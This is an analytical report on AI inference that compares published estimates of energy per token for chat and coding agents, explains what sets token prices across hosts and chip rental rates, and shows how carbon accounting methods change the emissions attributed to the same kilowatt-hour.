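| Estimate | Tokens (millions) | Energy (kWh) | Watt-hours per million tokens |
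|---|---|---|---|
| Vartziotis and colleagues, output tokens only | 993 | 10 | 10 |
| Hausfather, eight weeks | 3,200 | 170 | 53 |
| Couch, median session | 0.59 | 0.041 | 69 |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, with cache reading | 993 | 250 | 250 |

Couch's and Hausfather's estimates agree, but they are not independent. Both assume that a cached token uses about a tenth of the energy of a fresh one, because Anthropic's prices have that ratio, and Hausfather used Couch's rates in one of his three methods. He also tried ratios from 1% to 25%, and this variation accounts for most of the range in his estimates. In the typical request that Vartziotis and colleagues modelled, rereading the cached tokens takes 3.7 watt-hours of chip energy, while processing them as new text would take 13.0. That is a ratio of about 28%, higher than any Hausfather tried. No provider has published a measurement that could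 settle which ratio is right.

Luo and colleagues measured an agent's energy use on their own server. They ran an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters on 50 software-repair tasks, one after another, and each task used an average of 2,989 kilojoules (830 watt-hours). Per output token, the server used 63 times as much energy as when it answered a steady stream of chat requests. The chips' power fell from about 800 watts to 150 while the agent ran tools, but the processors stayed busy, and the server handled no other users' requests during that time.

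A commercial provider would use those gaps to serve other customers, and much of the tool work would run on the customer's computer, outside the provider's electricity bill. Luo and colleagues' 830 watt-hours is therefore a poor estimate for a commercial agent, even one with a model of the same size. At the energy per token of their busy chat server, generating the agent's output would have used only about 13 watt-hours, but that figure leaves out the effect of the agent's long context. The energy use on a shared service probably lies between these two figures.

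One typed request can start anything from a single short answer to hours of work, so Mytton argues in *Energy use of AI inference* (2026) for measuring energy per completed task. That would count retries, tool calls and hidden reasoning, which a figure per query can miss. But tasks also vary in size. The database *TokWatt* gives 321 watt-hours for a coding session, but this is only the midpoint between Couch's figure of 41 and Hausfather's figure of 600.

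### How much of the spread is real?

*TokWatt*, compiled by Abderaouf Bahi, attributes most of the disagreement to differences in the equipment counted and the kind of task. Bahi adjusted 33 published estimates for a short chat answer so that they all covered chips, host computers and facility overhead. He multiplied chip-only figures by 1.72 and those missing only facility overhead by 1.13. Even with the same equipment counted, the estimates ranged from 0.032 to 3.3 watt-hours, a factor of about 100.

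Differences in equipment therefore explain only a small part of that spread. The lowest estimate is for an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and the highest is de Vries's 2023 estimate. When Bahi kept only the estimates for the default ChatGPT or Gemini model, or for a typical large commercial service, the range shrank to 0.24–0.42 watt-hours. These are the five chat figures at the start of this section. Because they agree, 3 watt-hours is unlikely for ordinary chat in 2025. But they establish the value only to within a factor of about two, because three of the five are calculations with similar assumptions about hardware and the two company figures describe requests of unknown length.

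Adjusting a figure to include equipment it left out doesn't correct for differences in load. Bahi multiplied Google's chip-only figure of 0.10 Wh by 1.72 to account for the rest of the equipment and got 0.17 Wh. That is still 28% below the 0.24 Wh that Google measured for the whole service, because the 0.10 Wh figure came from Google's most efficient sites.

For a single service, measuring the whole facility's energy instead of only the chips' changes the result by a factor of about 1.7 to 2. Using a median instead of an average can change it by a factor of about 1.8, judging by Oviedo and colleagues' model. Together, these choices could lead two careful analysts to publish figures for the same service that differ by a factor of three or four, even if they agreed on how much energy each machine uses.

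Larger gaps mostly reflect real differences in energy use, or wrong assumptions about them. Oviedo and colleagues' median energy use for short answers varies about tenfold between models, and running requests one at a time can raise energy use by a similar factor. Lengthening the output from 300 to 5,000 tokens raises energy use 13-fold. Hausfather's average prompt to a coding agent uses about 440 times as much energy as OpenAI's average query, and the low end of his range is more than 170 times as much.

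Uncertainty about agents' energy use now affects estimates of total demand far more than uncertainty about chat. Bahi's example of a day's use comes to 176 watt-hours, for twenty short answers, three reasoning answers, one long document, two images and one coding agent task. Doubling the figure for a short answer would add 7 watt-hours to the total, while moving the agent's task from the bottom to the top of Hausfather's range would add 230 watt-hours.

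## What sets the price of a token?

Electricity affects the price of a token through the provider's power bill, which is small compared with the cost of its chips. A provider could therefore halve the energy it uses per token with little effect on the price, and it can also raise the price without using more energy.

Providers pay for servers by the hour and sell tokens by the million, so the price formula becomes:

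Price per million tokens = (server cost per hour ÷ millions of tokens served per hour) × (1 + markup)

Chips make up most of the server cost. The number of tokens served depends on the model, the hardware, the speed each user gets and how full the server is.

### Chips, buildings and power

Yang and Armour compared the cost of chips with the cost of the electricity they use. They used second-hand eBay prices for the chips in four machines and scaled each machine to the throughput of one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. The chips cost $24,000 to $34,000, and their electricity cost $500 to $1,700 a year at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over four years of continuous use, electricity would make up between 6% and 22% of the combined cost. These figures leave out host computers and cooling, which would add to both hardware and electricity costs.

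*How much do tokens really cost?*, by the statistician Hadley Wickham (2026), gives a fuller calculation for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* (Martindale, 2026) reported that the model undercut closed American models on price but needs expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at 4 bits each. Wickham assumed one server with eight Nvidia B300-generation chips, bought with borrowed money.

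| Item | Dollars per month | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Server ($550,000 over three years at 8% interest) | 17,000 | 74% |
| Space in a data centre | 3,750 | 16% |
| Smaller items | 950 | 4% |
| Electricity | 700 | 3% |
| Bandwidth | 600 | 3% |
| Total | 23,000 | 100% |

Wickham took the server's speed of 6,000 tokens per second per chip from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Eight chips running at full capacity all month would produce about 124 billion tokens. At 75% utilisation they would produce 93 billion, at a serving cost of 25 cents per million tokens.

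He calls the analysis crude, and he used Anthropic's Claude to find many of the costs. The analysis leaves out staff costs and the server's resale value. He guesses that the server would be worth $150,000 after three years, and including that would lower the cost to about 20 cents.

The speed is harder to estimate. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 performance per dollar* puts the cost on B300 chips at 14 cents per million tokens when each user receives 76 tokens per second. This is for a large owner whose chips each cost $2.26 an hour. That implies each chip produces about 4,500 tokens per second. At that speed per chip, Wickham's cost would rise to 33 cents per million tokens.

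Both figures come from replayed coding sessions and include every token, even the cached input that makes up most of the tokens an agent processes. A chat service with little caching would serve far fewer tokens per hour, so each token would cost more.

### Electricity's share of the price

A second post by Wickham, *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?* (2026), estimates the electricity used for the same tokens. At full load, eight chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, plus 1.5 kilowatts for the rest of the server, draw 12.7 kilowatts. A PUE of 1.25 raises this to 15.9 kilowatts.

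A server at partial load uses more energy per token, because idle chips still draw about 30% of their full power. Wickham puts the increase at 10% for a server at 75% load. He multiplied the 15.9 kilowatts by 1.10 to get 17.5, then divided a month's electricity at that power by the 93 billion tokens served at 75% load, which gave 0.14 kilowatt-hours per million tokens.

This counts the low load twice. The 10% is already an increase per token, so it should be applied using the 124 billion tokens of a full server. Wickham's calculation also implies that the server draws more power at 75% load than at 100%. Under his own assumptions, the server draws 30% of its full power when idle and 82.5% at 75% load, or 13.1 kilowatts. Over a month, that comes to about 9,400 kilowatt-hours for 93 billion tokens, or 0.10 kilowatt-hours per million. This is between the estimates for coding agents by Couch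 and Hausfather, at 0.05 to 0.07, and the 0.25 that Vartziotis and colleagues calculated.

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a million tokens costs 1 cent. Wickham paid an average of 69 cents per million tokens for Kimi K3, so electricity was about 1.5% of the price, or 2% with his uncorrected figure. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the corrected share to 3%.

These shares are well below those that some analysts assume. Electricity is 7% of the price under the assumptions of the Effective Altruism Forum post that derived energy from price, and 9% of costs in Vanderbauwhede's estimate. The difference comes partly from the hardware. Wickham's server costs about $43 for each watt it draws, so three years of electricity costs far less than the server.

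A server's load affects its cost per token much more than its energy per token. The table uses Wickham's assumptions at four levels of load and keeps the monthly cost at $23,000.

| Load | Tokens per month (billions) | Serving cost per million tokens | Kilowatt-hours per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 124 | $0.18 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 93 | $0.25 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 62 | $0.37 | 0.12 |
| 25% | 31 | $0.74 | 0.17 |

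When load falls to a quarter of capacity, the cost per token quadruples, while the energy per token rises to 1.9 times its full-load level. The provider pays the whole price of its chips whether or not they are busy, but an idle chip uses less than a third of its full power.

These numbers support Wickham's claim that electricity is the main marginal cost of a token. Once a server is running, another million tokens use about 0.06 kilowatt-hours, which costs 0.6 cents. But a provider that charged only the marginal cost would never recover the price of the server, so the marginal cost is a lower limit on the price but a poor guide to what customers pay.

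### One model at many prices

Any company with enough chips can host Kimi K3, and each host uses nearly the same FLOPs per token. Wickham collected the prices of 21 hosts from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many providers. The table lists some of these prices in dollars per million tokens. The last two columns give the blended price, which is the total bill divided by the total number of tokens, for two workloads. The first is an agent that reads 20 input tokens per output token, with 95% of its input coming from the cache. The second is a chat that reads four input tokens per output token, with no caching.

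| Host | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Blended, agent | Blended, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer | 0.28 | 0.13 | 9.60 | 0.59 | 2.14 |
| Inference.net | 0.23 | 0.20 | 16.50 | 0.97 | 3.48 |
| Moonshot AI and five others | 3.00 | 0.30 | 15.00 | 1.13 | 5.40 |
| AkashML | 1.20 | 1.20 | 14.00 | 1.81 | 3.76 |

AkashML is the most expensive host for the agent because it gives no discount on cached input. It charges three times as much as the cheapest host for the agent, but costs less than Moonshot for a chat.

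Output makes up 5% of the agent's tokens but 63% of its bill at Moonshot's rates, so a customer's average price depends heavily on the mix of input and output tokens. Wickham's use of Kimi K3 had about 130 input tokens for each output token, which is one reason he paid 69 cents per million tokens, while the agent in the table would cost $1.13 per million.

He also paid about 66 cents per million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, slightly less than for Kimi K3, although he favours Kimi K3 for its cost-effectiveness. Fresh input explains much of this. It made up 8% of his Kimi K3 tokens and, at $3 per million, would account for about a third of his Kimi K3 bill. His records for Opus 5.5 contain almost no fresh input.

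Providers usually charge less for an input token than for an output token, though both need about the same amount of arithmetic with the model's weights. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates the difference in cost for Llama 3 70B on H100 chips that rent for $2 an hour. If the chips' arithmetic units ran at the highest speed they can sustain, a million tokens would cost 11 cents of chip time. Generating output (decode) at the response speeds customers expect uses only about 17% of that capacity, which raises the cost to about 70 cents. Processing input (prefill) can probably use half the capacity or more, so it costs 22 cents or less. Input should therefore sell for about a third of the price of output, which was roughly the ratio in OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o.

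The wider market is close to this on average. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that output on OpenRouter cost a median of three times as much as input. Half of the models had ratios between two and five, and more capable models tended to have higher ones. The FinOps Foundation, an industry body for managing technology spending, says output typically costs three to five times as much as input. It also notes that many providers bill hidden reasoning as output, so customers can pay for text they never see.

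Individual hosts' prices differ much more from the technical ratio. Moonshot charges five times as much for Kimi K3's output as for fresh input, Wafer charges 34 times as much, and Inference.net charges 72 times as much. The same chips do similar work in each case, so these ratios must reflect which prices each host expects customers to compare.

Moonshot charges a tenth of its usual input price for tokens read from the cache, and Anthropic charges a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2. Both discounts are larger than the energy saving from caching that Vartziotis and colleagues estimated, so cached tokens may make up a smaller share of an agent's bill than of its energy use.

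**Long texts.** Most providers charge the same output rate whatever the length of the text, though each output token costs more to generate as the cache grows. Erdil calculates this cost for Mistral Large 2, which caches about 360 kilobytes for each token of text. With 100,000 tokens of text, the chips have to read 36 gigabytes to generate one more. At $2 an hour for an H100, the reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens, compared with 6 cents for a text of 1,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 caches about a sixth as much per token, so its cost rises much more slowly.

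**Precision.** Storing a model's weights in fewer bits also lowers the serving cost. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B costs 70 cents per million tokens with 16-bit weights, 37 cents with 8-bit and 23 cents with 4-bit, and that it runs faster with each reduction in precision.

### Paying for speed, and being paid to wait

A provider can give each user a faster response by running smaller batches on more chips, but each token then takes up more chip time. SemiAnalysis measured this effect for Kimi K3 on B300 chips. Raising the speed from 76 to 161 tokens per second for each user cut the number of simultaneous sessions from about seven to one and increased the cost from 14 to 30 cents per million tokens. If the server's power stayed about the same, its energy per token also doubled, so cost and energy rise together when a provider chooses faster responses.

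In Erdil's simplest model, the fastest possible service costs three times as much per token as the cheapest, because its chips spend only a third of their time on reading and arithmetic. Splitting a language model across more chips shortens the time each chip needs for reading and arithmetic, but lengthens the time the chips spend exchanging results. The total time is shortest when the exchanges take twice as long as the reading and arithmetic.

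Erdil's full model matched real prices only if customers valued a token roughly in proportion to the cube of its speed, so that a token delivered twice as fast was worth about eight times as much. This would explain why hosts don't all run the largest batches they can.

Adding requests to a quiet server, by contrast, lowers the cost per token. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), a paper on estimating serving costs, cites tests on Nvidia's A800 chips in which the cost per token fell by a factor of 2.6 as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. The tests started at 8 requests, so they missed the range below about five, where the cost falls fastest.

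Demirer and colleagues found that among hosts of the same open-weight model, prices rose with speed, but speed explained only part of the differences between them. A faster host sometimes charges less than a slower one. In early October 2026, according to the price tracker *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), the host Relace charged $13 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 and delivered 150 tokens per second. Inference.net charged $14, delivered 7 tokens per second and took almost a minute to return the first token.

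Customers who can wait may pay less than the standard rate. The FinOps Foundation's *Managing AI Token Costs from Direct Model Provider APIs* lists batching, along with caching, as a way to cut the bill. In batching, the customer submits a set of requests and lets the provider choose when to run them, which can fill hours when the chips would otherwise be idle. On Wickham's server the extra electricity would cost 0.6 cents per million tokens, so almost any price adds to the provider's income. A batch discount therefore reflects the value of idle capacity much more than any saving in energy.

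Subscribers pay a fixed fee, however much of their token allowance they use. Wickham cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that a $200 monthly plan provides tokens worth $2,000 to $10,000 at list prices. A customer who used the whole allowance would pay 2% to 10% of the list price, though the tokens would take just as much electricity to generate. Light users may pay more than list price per token.

Providers limit how much computing customers can get for a flat fee. The FinOps Foundation reports that in April 2026 Anthropic replaced the token allowances in its enterprise contracts with a fee per user plus tokens bought in advance. The company also stopped customers from using flat-rate plans through other companies' agent tools. Industry analysts had estimated that those tools used about five times more computing per dollar than the subscription price could support.

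### Markups and competition

Competition keeps markups on open-weight models fairly low, though estimates vary. Erdil found that in 2024 the host Fireworks charged 20 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 8B and 90 cents for Llama 3 70B, in each case less than twice the cost of renting the chips.

Wickham's figures imply higher markups. At a serving cost of 25 cents, Wafer's agent price of 59 cents is a markup of 140%, and Moonshot's $1.13 is a markup of 350%. The hosts' prices range from about 2.4 to 7 times his estimate of the cost, so his numbers don't fully support his conclusion that token prices are "reasonably accurate measurements of the underlying cost". They do make it unlikely that all these hosts are selling below cost, at least if the hosts pay what he assumed for chips.

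Closed models cost much more than open-weight ones of similar ability. Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models on OpenRouter, using an index that combines eight benchmarks. After controlling for the index score, the length of text a model accepts and other features, they found that open-weight models cost 87% less per input token. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis put the gap at about 90% in the 2026 journal version. An 87% gap means a closed model sells for nearly eight times as much as a comparable open-weight one, even if both cost the same to serve.

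That assumption may not hold, because a closed model might be larger or better in ways that benchmarks miss. Demirer and colleagues suggest that customers may also pay for a trusted brand, privacy or support. Closed models still handled about three quarters of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, so many customers find them worth the higher price.

Prices also vary more for open-weight models than for closed ones, both between hosts and over time. A company needs a contract with a closed model's creator to host it, and prices for the same closed model hardly differ between hosts. For some open-weight models, the standard deviation of hosts' prices was as much as 1.7 times the mean. Weighted by use, the price of an open-weight model changed in 10.5% of weeks, compared with 0.9% for closed models. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at almost the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the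 two may have cost different amounts to serve.

A model's price can also depend on its place in a company's range. When Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen in November 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the cheapest Gemini 4 model cost not much less than its "much bigger siblings". If FLOPs set the price, the difference would be much larger.

Closed providers have to recover the cost of training from their customers, whereas a company that hosts someone else's open-weight model does not. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that a 1% higher training cost goes with a 0.43% higher price for use, but the estimate rests on only 18 models and is barely statistically significant. Expensive training runs also tend to produce larger models, which cost more to serve, so some of the association may come from serving costs rather than the recovery of training costs.

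Du also attributes the high price of reasoning models to market power. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1, and DeepSeek then offered R1 at 55 cents. Du argues that if reasoning were inherently expensive, no company could have sold it profitably at that price. R1's price shows that reasoning need not cost $15, but o1 may have been a larger model, and DeepSeek may have accepted a low profit or a loss. Du's average premium of 31.5 times for reasoning models covers only four quarters, in which it ranged from 0.5 to 83 times.

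Competition among language-model companies has increased. A standard measure of market concentration is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares in per cent, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Du estimates that the language-model market's score fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. At that level, the market is still highly concentrated under American regulators' 2023 merger guidelines, which set the threshold at 1,800.

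*AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) states that token prices are typically "far below actual marginal cost" because providers want market share, but it gives no cost data. This is almost certainly wrong for Kimi K3, since the marginal cost on a running server is under one cent per million tokens and the cheapest host charges 59 cents. A price can more easily fall below the average cost, which includes the chips, or below a total that also includes training. Wickham suspects that some of the cheapest hosts are spending investors' money to attract customers, and he sees the clearest subsidies in subscriptions.

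A provider may have good reasons to accept a low markup for a time. According to the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, charging a simple rate per token maximises the total value that users get, which suggests that providers are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. In the paper's model, a cheap open-weight competitor draws away the users who value AI least, while those who value it most stay with the closed provider's premium model. The closed provider's best response is to cut prices for the users in between, even though its costs have not changed.

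### Chip rents in 2026

Many hosts rent chips by the hour, and those rents rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices on 1 October, according to TMTPost's Chinese news report *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

| Nvidia chip | Before 1 October ($ per hour) | From 1 October ($ per hour) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.85 | 4.50 | 17% |
| H200 | 4.50 | 5.40 | 20% |
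| B200 | 7.15 | 8.50 | 19% |
| B300 | 7.85 | 9.50 | 21% |

Even old chips became more expensive. Rent for the H100, which dates from 2022, rose by 22% in a month on the trading platform Ornn, from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in early September, although it would normally fall as newer chips replace it. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), who reported the rise in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, attributes it to companies that could not get enough of the newer chips. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to serve them.

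GPU rental prices vary by chip and by how they are measured. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For newer chips, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300 in late November.

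Wickham assumed that a chip costs about $4 an hour. The table shows how the cost of serving Kimi K3 changes with the hourly cost of a chip, using his assumptions about speed and load.

| Cost of a B300 chip | Dollars per hour | Serving cost per million tokens | Kilowatt-hours per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large owner (SemiAnalysis, July) | 2.26 | $0.14 | 0.10 |
| Wickham's assumption | 4.00 | $0.25 | 0.10 |
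| Nebius, on demand from October | 9.50 | $0.59 | 0.10 |
| Implied rental price, late November | 10.85 | $0.67 | 0.10 |

The serving cost varies almost fivefold, while the electricity doesn't change. At the late-November rent, Moonshot's price of $1.13 for agent work would leave a markup of 0.7, and Wafer's 59 cents would be below cost. Hosts that own their chips, or that signed long contracts before the rent increase, pay much less, so a price that loses money for one host can be profitable for another.

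Newer hardware has pushed the cost per token the other way. SemiAnalysis compared the B300 server with Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack that connects 72 chips of the same generation closely enough to run one very large model together. Each chip costs its owner nearly the same per hour in both, $2.31 in the rack and $2.26 in the server.

| Speed for each user (tokens per second) | B300 server, cost per million tokens | GB300 NVL72, cost per million tokens | Saving |
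|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | $0.14 | $0.036 | 74% |
| 119 | $0.19 | $0.058 | 70% |
| 161 | $0.30 | $0.065 | 79% |

Because the hourly cost is almost equal, the saving comes from each chip producing more tokens. At 76 tokens per second per user, the rack ran about 171 sessions at once with only nine times as many chips as the B300 server, which ran about 7. If a chip draws similar power in both systems, energy per token also falls by roughly three quarters. The saving is largest for models as big as Kimi K3, whose parameters leave little room for caches on eight chips.

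Some hosts cut their prices while rents were rising. Between 5 October and 3 November, Wafer's price for Kimi K3 on the agent workload fell from $1.15 to 59 cents per million tokens, and Relace's fell from $1.06 to 64 cents. Better software or hardware may explain part of these cuts, but customers could not tell from the price whether the electricity used per token had fallen.

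## Why can the same kilowatt-hour carry different emissions?

Even when a request's electricity use is known exactly, its estimated emissions depend on the carbon intensity the analyst chooses. Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for its median Gemini text prompt, which corresponds to between 0.02 and 0.15 grams of CO2-equivalent across defensible choices of intensity.

A grid's carbon intensity is the average emissions per kilowatt-hour of its power stations, weighted by output, so it varies by place and hour with which stations are running. Wind turbines and nuclear reactors emit almost nothing while they run, whereas gas plants emit several hundred grams per kilowatt-hour and coal plants around a thousand. Within the United States, carbon intensity differs more than fivefold between regions, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), which proposes a method for companies to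 count the emissions of the AI services they buy.

### Counting by grid or by contract

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol divides a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers the fuel the company burns itself, Scope 2 covers the electricity and heat it buys, and Scope 3 covers everything else, including the manufacture of its equipment. Under the Protocol, the company reports a location-based figure for Scope 2 and, if it holds contracts for its power, a market-based one.

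Suppose a grid generates 100 kilowatt-hours, half from wind and half from gas that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The grid emits 20,000 grams, an average of 200 per kilowatt-hour. At that average, a data centre that uses 20 kilowatt-hours has location-based emissions of 4,000 grams. If it buys certificates that give it the sole right to claim 20 kilowatt-hours of the wind power, its market-based emissions fall to zero, even though the power stations run exactly as before.

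The certificates should raise the figure for the other customers, who now share 30 kilowatt-hours of wind and 50 of gas. This remaining mix, which accountants call the residual mix, averages 250 grams per kilowatt-hour. If the others keep using the grid average of 200, all the customers together report 16,000 grams, and another 4,000 grams of emissions appear in nobody's accounts. This happens in practice because comprehensive residual-mix figures exist only for Europe.

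Supporters of the market-based method argue that certificates and long contracts help to finance clean power stations, and that a location-based figure does not reflect the buyer's contribution. This argument is strong for a contract that gets a new wind farm built but weak for certificates from a dam that has run for decades.

Elsworth and colleagues give both intensities for Google. In 2024, the grids that supplied Google's data centres emitted an average of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour. Google subtracts 251 grams for its clean-power purchases, leaving 94. At that intensity, the electricity for the median prompt accounts for 0.023 grams. Google then adds 0.010 grams, mostly for making the chips and their host computers, and rounds the published total to 0.03 grams.

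Dividing 0.03 grams by 0.24 watt-hours gives about 125 grams per kilowatt-hour. This figure includes emissions from manufacturing as well as electricity, so it is not the carbon intensity of the electricity alone. Applying it to another company's electricity would mean assuming that the company has Google's electricity contracts and hardware.

The table applies four intensities to the same 0.24 watt-hours. The last column adds Google's 0.010 grams for hardware each time.

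| Source of the intensity | Grams per kWh | Electricity only (grams) | With hardware (grams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, market-based, 2024 | 94 | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| US grid average | 341 | 0.082 | 0.092 |
| Google, location-based, 2024 | 345 | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Gas burned on site | 640 | 0.154 | 0.164 |

Between 2023 and 2024, Google's location-based intensity fell by 6%, from 366 to 345 grams, while its market-based intensity fell by 30%, from 135 to 94. Most of the drop in the market-based figure, which Google applies to its prompts, therefore came from contracts rather than cleaner grids. In 2025 the company's electricity use rose by 37% while its Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 emissions fell by 2%, as ESG Today reported in *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* (2026).

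Alphabet, Google's parent company, publishes both Scope 2 figures by region. Its 2025 values, in millions of tonnes, appear with Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*.

| Region | Location-based | Market-based | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 11.67 | 0.78 | 15 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 1.10 | 0.13 | 8 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.01 | 9 |
| Asia Pacific | 2.25 | 1.88 | 1.2 |
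| World | 15.15 | 2.82 | 5.4 |

The ratio between location-based and market-based emissions varies by region. Asia Pacific accounts for 15% of Alphabet's location-based total but two thirds of its market-based total, because the company's purchases of renewable electricity there offset so little. Alphabet still reports that it bought renewable electricity equal to 100% of its use. That percentage is calculated from worldwide purchases and consumption over a year, so a surplus in one region can make up for a shortfall in another.

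A provider could also choose which product to credit with its clean power. If a company covers half its electricity with certificates and assigns all of them to its chatbot, the chatbot's market-based emissions fall to zero without any new purchase. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* therefore recommends that providers allocate clean power across their workloads in proportion to consumption and disclose their method. Google avoids the problem by using a company-wide average, but this gives a prompt answered in Asia the same carbon intensity as one answered in Iowa.

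### Average and marginal emissions

Location-based figures use the average emissions per kilowatt-hour across all the plants on a grid, but extra demand doesn't draw on all of them equally. On the invented grid above, the wind turbines already deliver everything they can. If the data centre uses one more kilowatt-hour, a gas plant burns more fuel to supply it, and emissions rise by 400 grams, twice the average. This increase per extra kilowatt-hour is called the short-run marginal intensity.

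Over several years, demand also affects which power stations get built. The added emissions from a new data centre may be small if developers respond by building wind farms and batteries, but may reach the full 400 grams per kilowatt-hour if they build gas plants. The long-run marginal intensity is the emissions added per extra kilowatt-hour when the effect of this construction is included.

Average intensity assigns each customer a share of the grid's existing emissions, and the shares add up to the full 20,000 grams. Marginal intensity measures how much a particular use adds to emissions. Marginal figures can't be summed across customers, because applying 400 grams to all 100 kilowatt-hours would give 40,000 grams, twice what the grid emits. An operator deciding whether to run a job tonight or at noon needs the short-run marginal figure, and a state deciding whether to approve a large data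 centre needs the long-run one.

There is a good case for using the long-run marginal rate for AI because, as *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* points out, data centres are now large enough to change what power companies build. But few analysts use it, and they disagree about the method. Nobody can directly measure which power stations exist only because of the added demand, so the result depends on a model of what power developers would have done without it. The paper recommends reporting both location-based and market-based figures, with the long-run marginal rate as an optional addition.

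The GHG Protocol consulted separately on methods for estimating such consequences. It intends companies to report them outside their inventories, which account for their own emissions.

### Matching clean power hour by hour

The emissions attributed to a data centre's electricity can depend on whether its clean-power purchases are counted by the hour or over a longer period. Suppose a data centre uses 1 megawatt-hour every hour, day and night, and its owner buys 24 megawatt-hours of solar power a day, all generated in eight hours around midday. Counted over a day or a year, the purchases cover all the electricity and the market-based emissions are zero. Counted hour by hour, they cover only eight of the 24 hours, and the other 16 megawatt-hours come from other generators. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, generating those 16 megawatt-hours emits 6.4 tonnes a day, or 267 grams for each kilowatt-hour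 the data centre uses.

Under the GHG Protocol's 2015 rules, companies should match contracts to consumption "as close as possible" in time, but they may match over a whole year. In October 2025 the Protocol proposed that large organisations match hour by hour and count only power that could plausibly reach them. The proposal drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. The Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports low support for both changes, especially among companies and industry groups.

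The dispute is mainly about how voluntary purchases of clean power cut emissions. On one view, they help only if they pay for new clean capacity that supplies power when and where the buyer uses it, so strict matching is essential. On the other, strict matching is expensive and would drive buyers away, leaving less money for renewable energy overall. Respondents also disagreed about whether a method that tracks purchases needs any physical link to consumption.

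The Protocol's board looked for a way to satisfy both camps. In July 2026, an informal poll found a supermajority in favour, in principle, of developing two separate market-based metrics, each with its own requirements and permitted claims (minutes in GHG Protocol, *Independent Standard Board*, 2026). The board has not decided whether companies would have to report both. The revision is now part of a joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization. GHG Protocol (2026) plans a public consultation on it in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the last quarter of 2028. Analysts may then have three official figures for the same kilowatt-hour instead of two.

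The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which sets rules for corporate climate targets, will require major energy users to disclose how well their clean power matches their consumption in each hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026). Google began using "granular certificates" in 2025, according to the trade publication Trellis. These record the hour in which a plant generated the power, so the buyer can compare it with the hour of use.

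### Gas turbines beside the data centre

Both of the Protocol's methods work best for electricity from the grid, but many developers in the United States plan to generate their own. Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, identified 59 data centres that plan to build power supplies on site. Their announced capacity is about 90 gigawatts, more than a quarter of all the data-centre capacity planned in the country. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* puts the share at roughly 30%, with natural gas supplying nearly three quarters of the on-site power.

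Thomas counts only about 2 gigawatts in operation in mid-2026, most of it at two sites near Memphis run by Elon Musk's xAI, while 60% of the 90 gigawatts is still at the stage of announcements or early plans. His company, Cleanview, expects between 5 and 13 gigawatts to be running by the end of 2027, according to its *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Permits are a common obstacle. New Mexico, for example, blocked a pipeline that was to supply a 2.45-gigawatt plant for one of OpenAI's sites. Some of these data centres will use on-site power only as a supplement, or until they get a grid connection. Another research firm, cited in Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026), tracks just 12 projects, with 10.6 gigawatts of capacity, that would use on-site power as their main supply.

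Emissions from on-site gas power depend on how efficiently the equipment turns heat into electricity. Burning natural gas releases about 200 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour of heat, so a plant that is 60% efficient emits about 340 grams per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and one that is 30% efficient emits about 670. Combined-cycle plants are the most efficient type but have long delivery times, so developers are buying truck-mounted generators, engines like those on cruise ships, and turbines designed for aircraft. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, which estimates the energy use of closed models, uses a default of 640 grams per kilowatt-hour for on-site gas. That would correspond to an efficiency of a little over 30% if the figure includes only emissions from burning the fuel.

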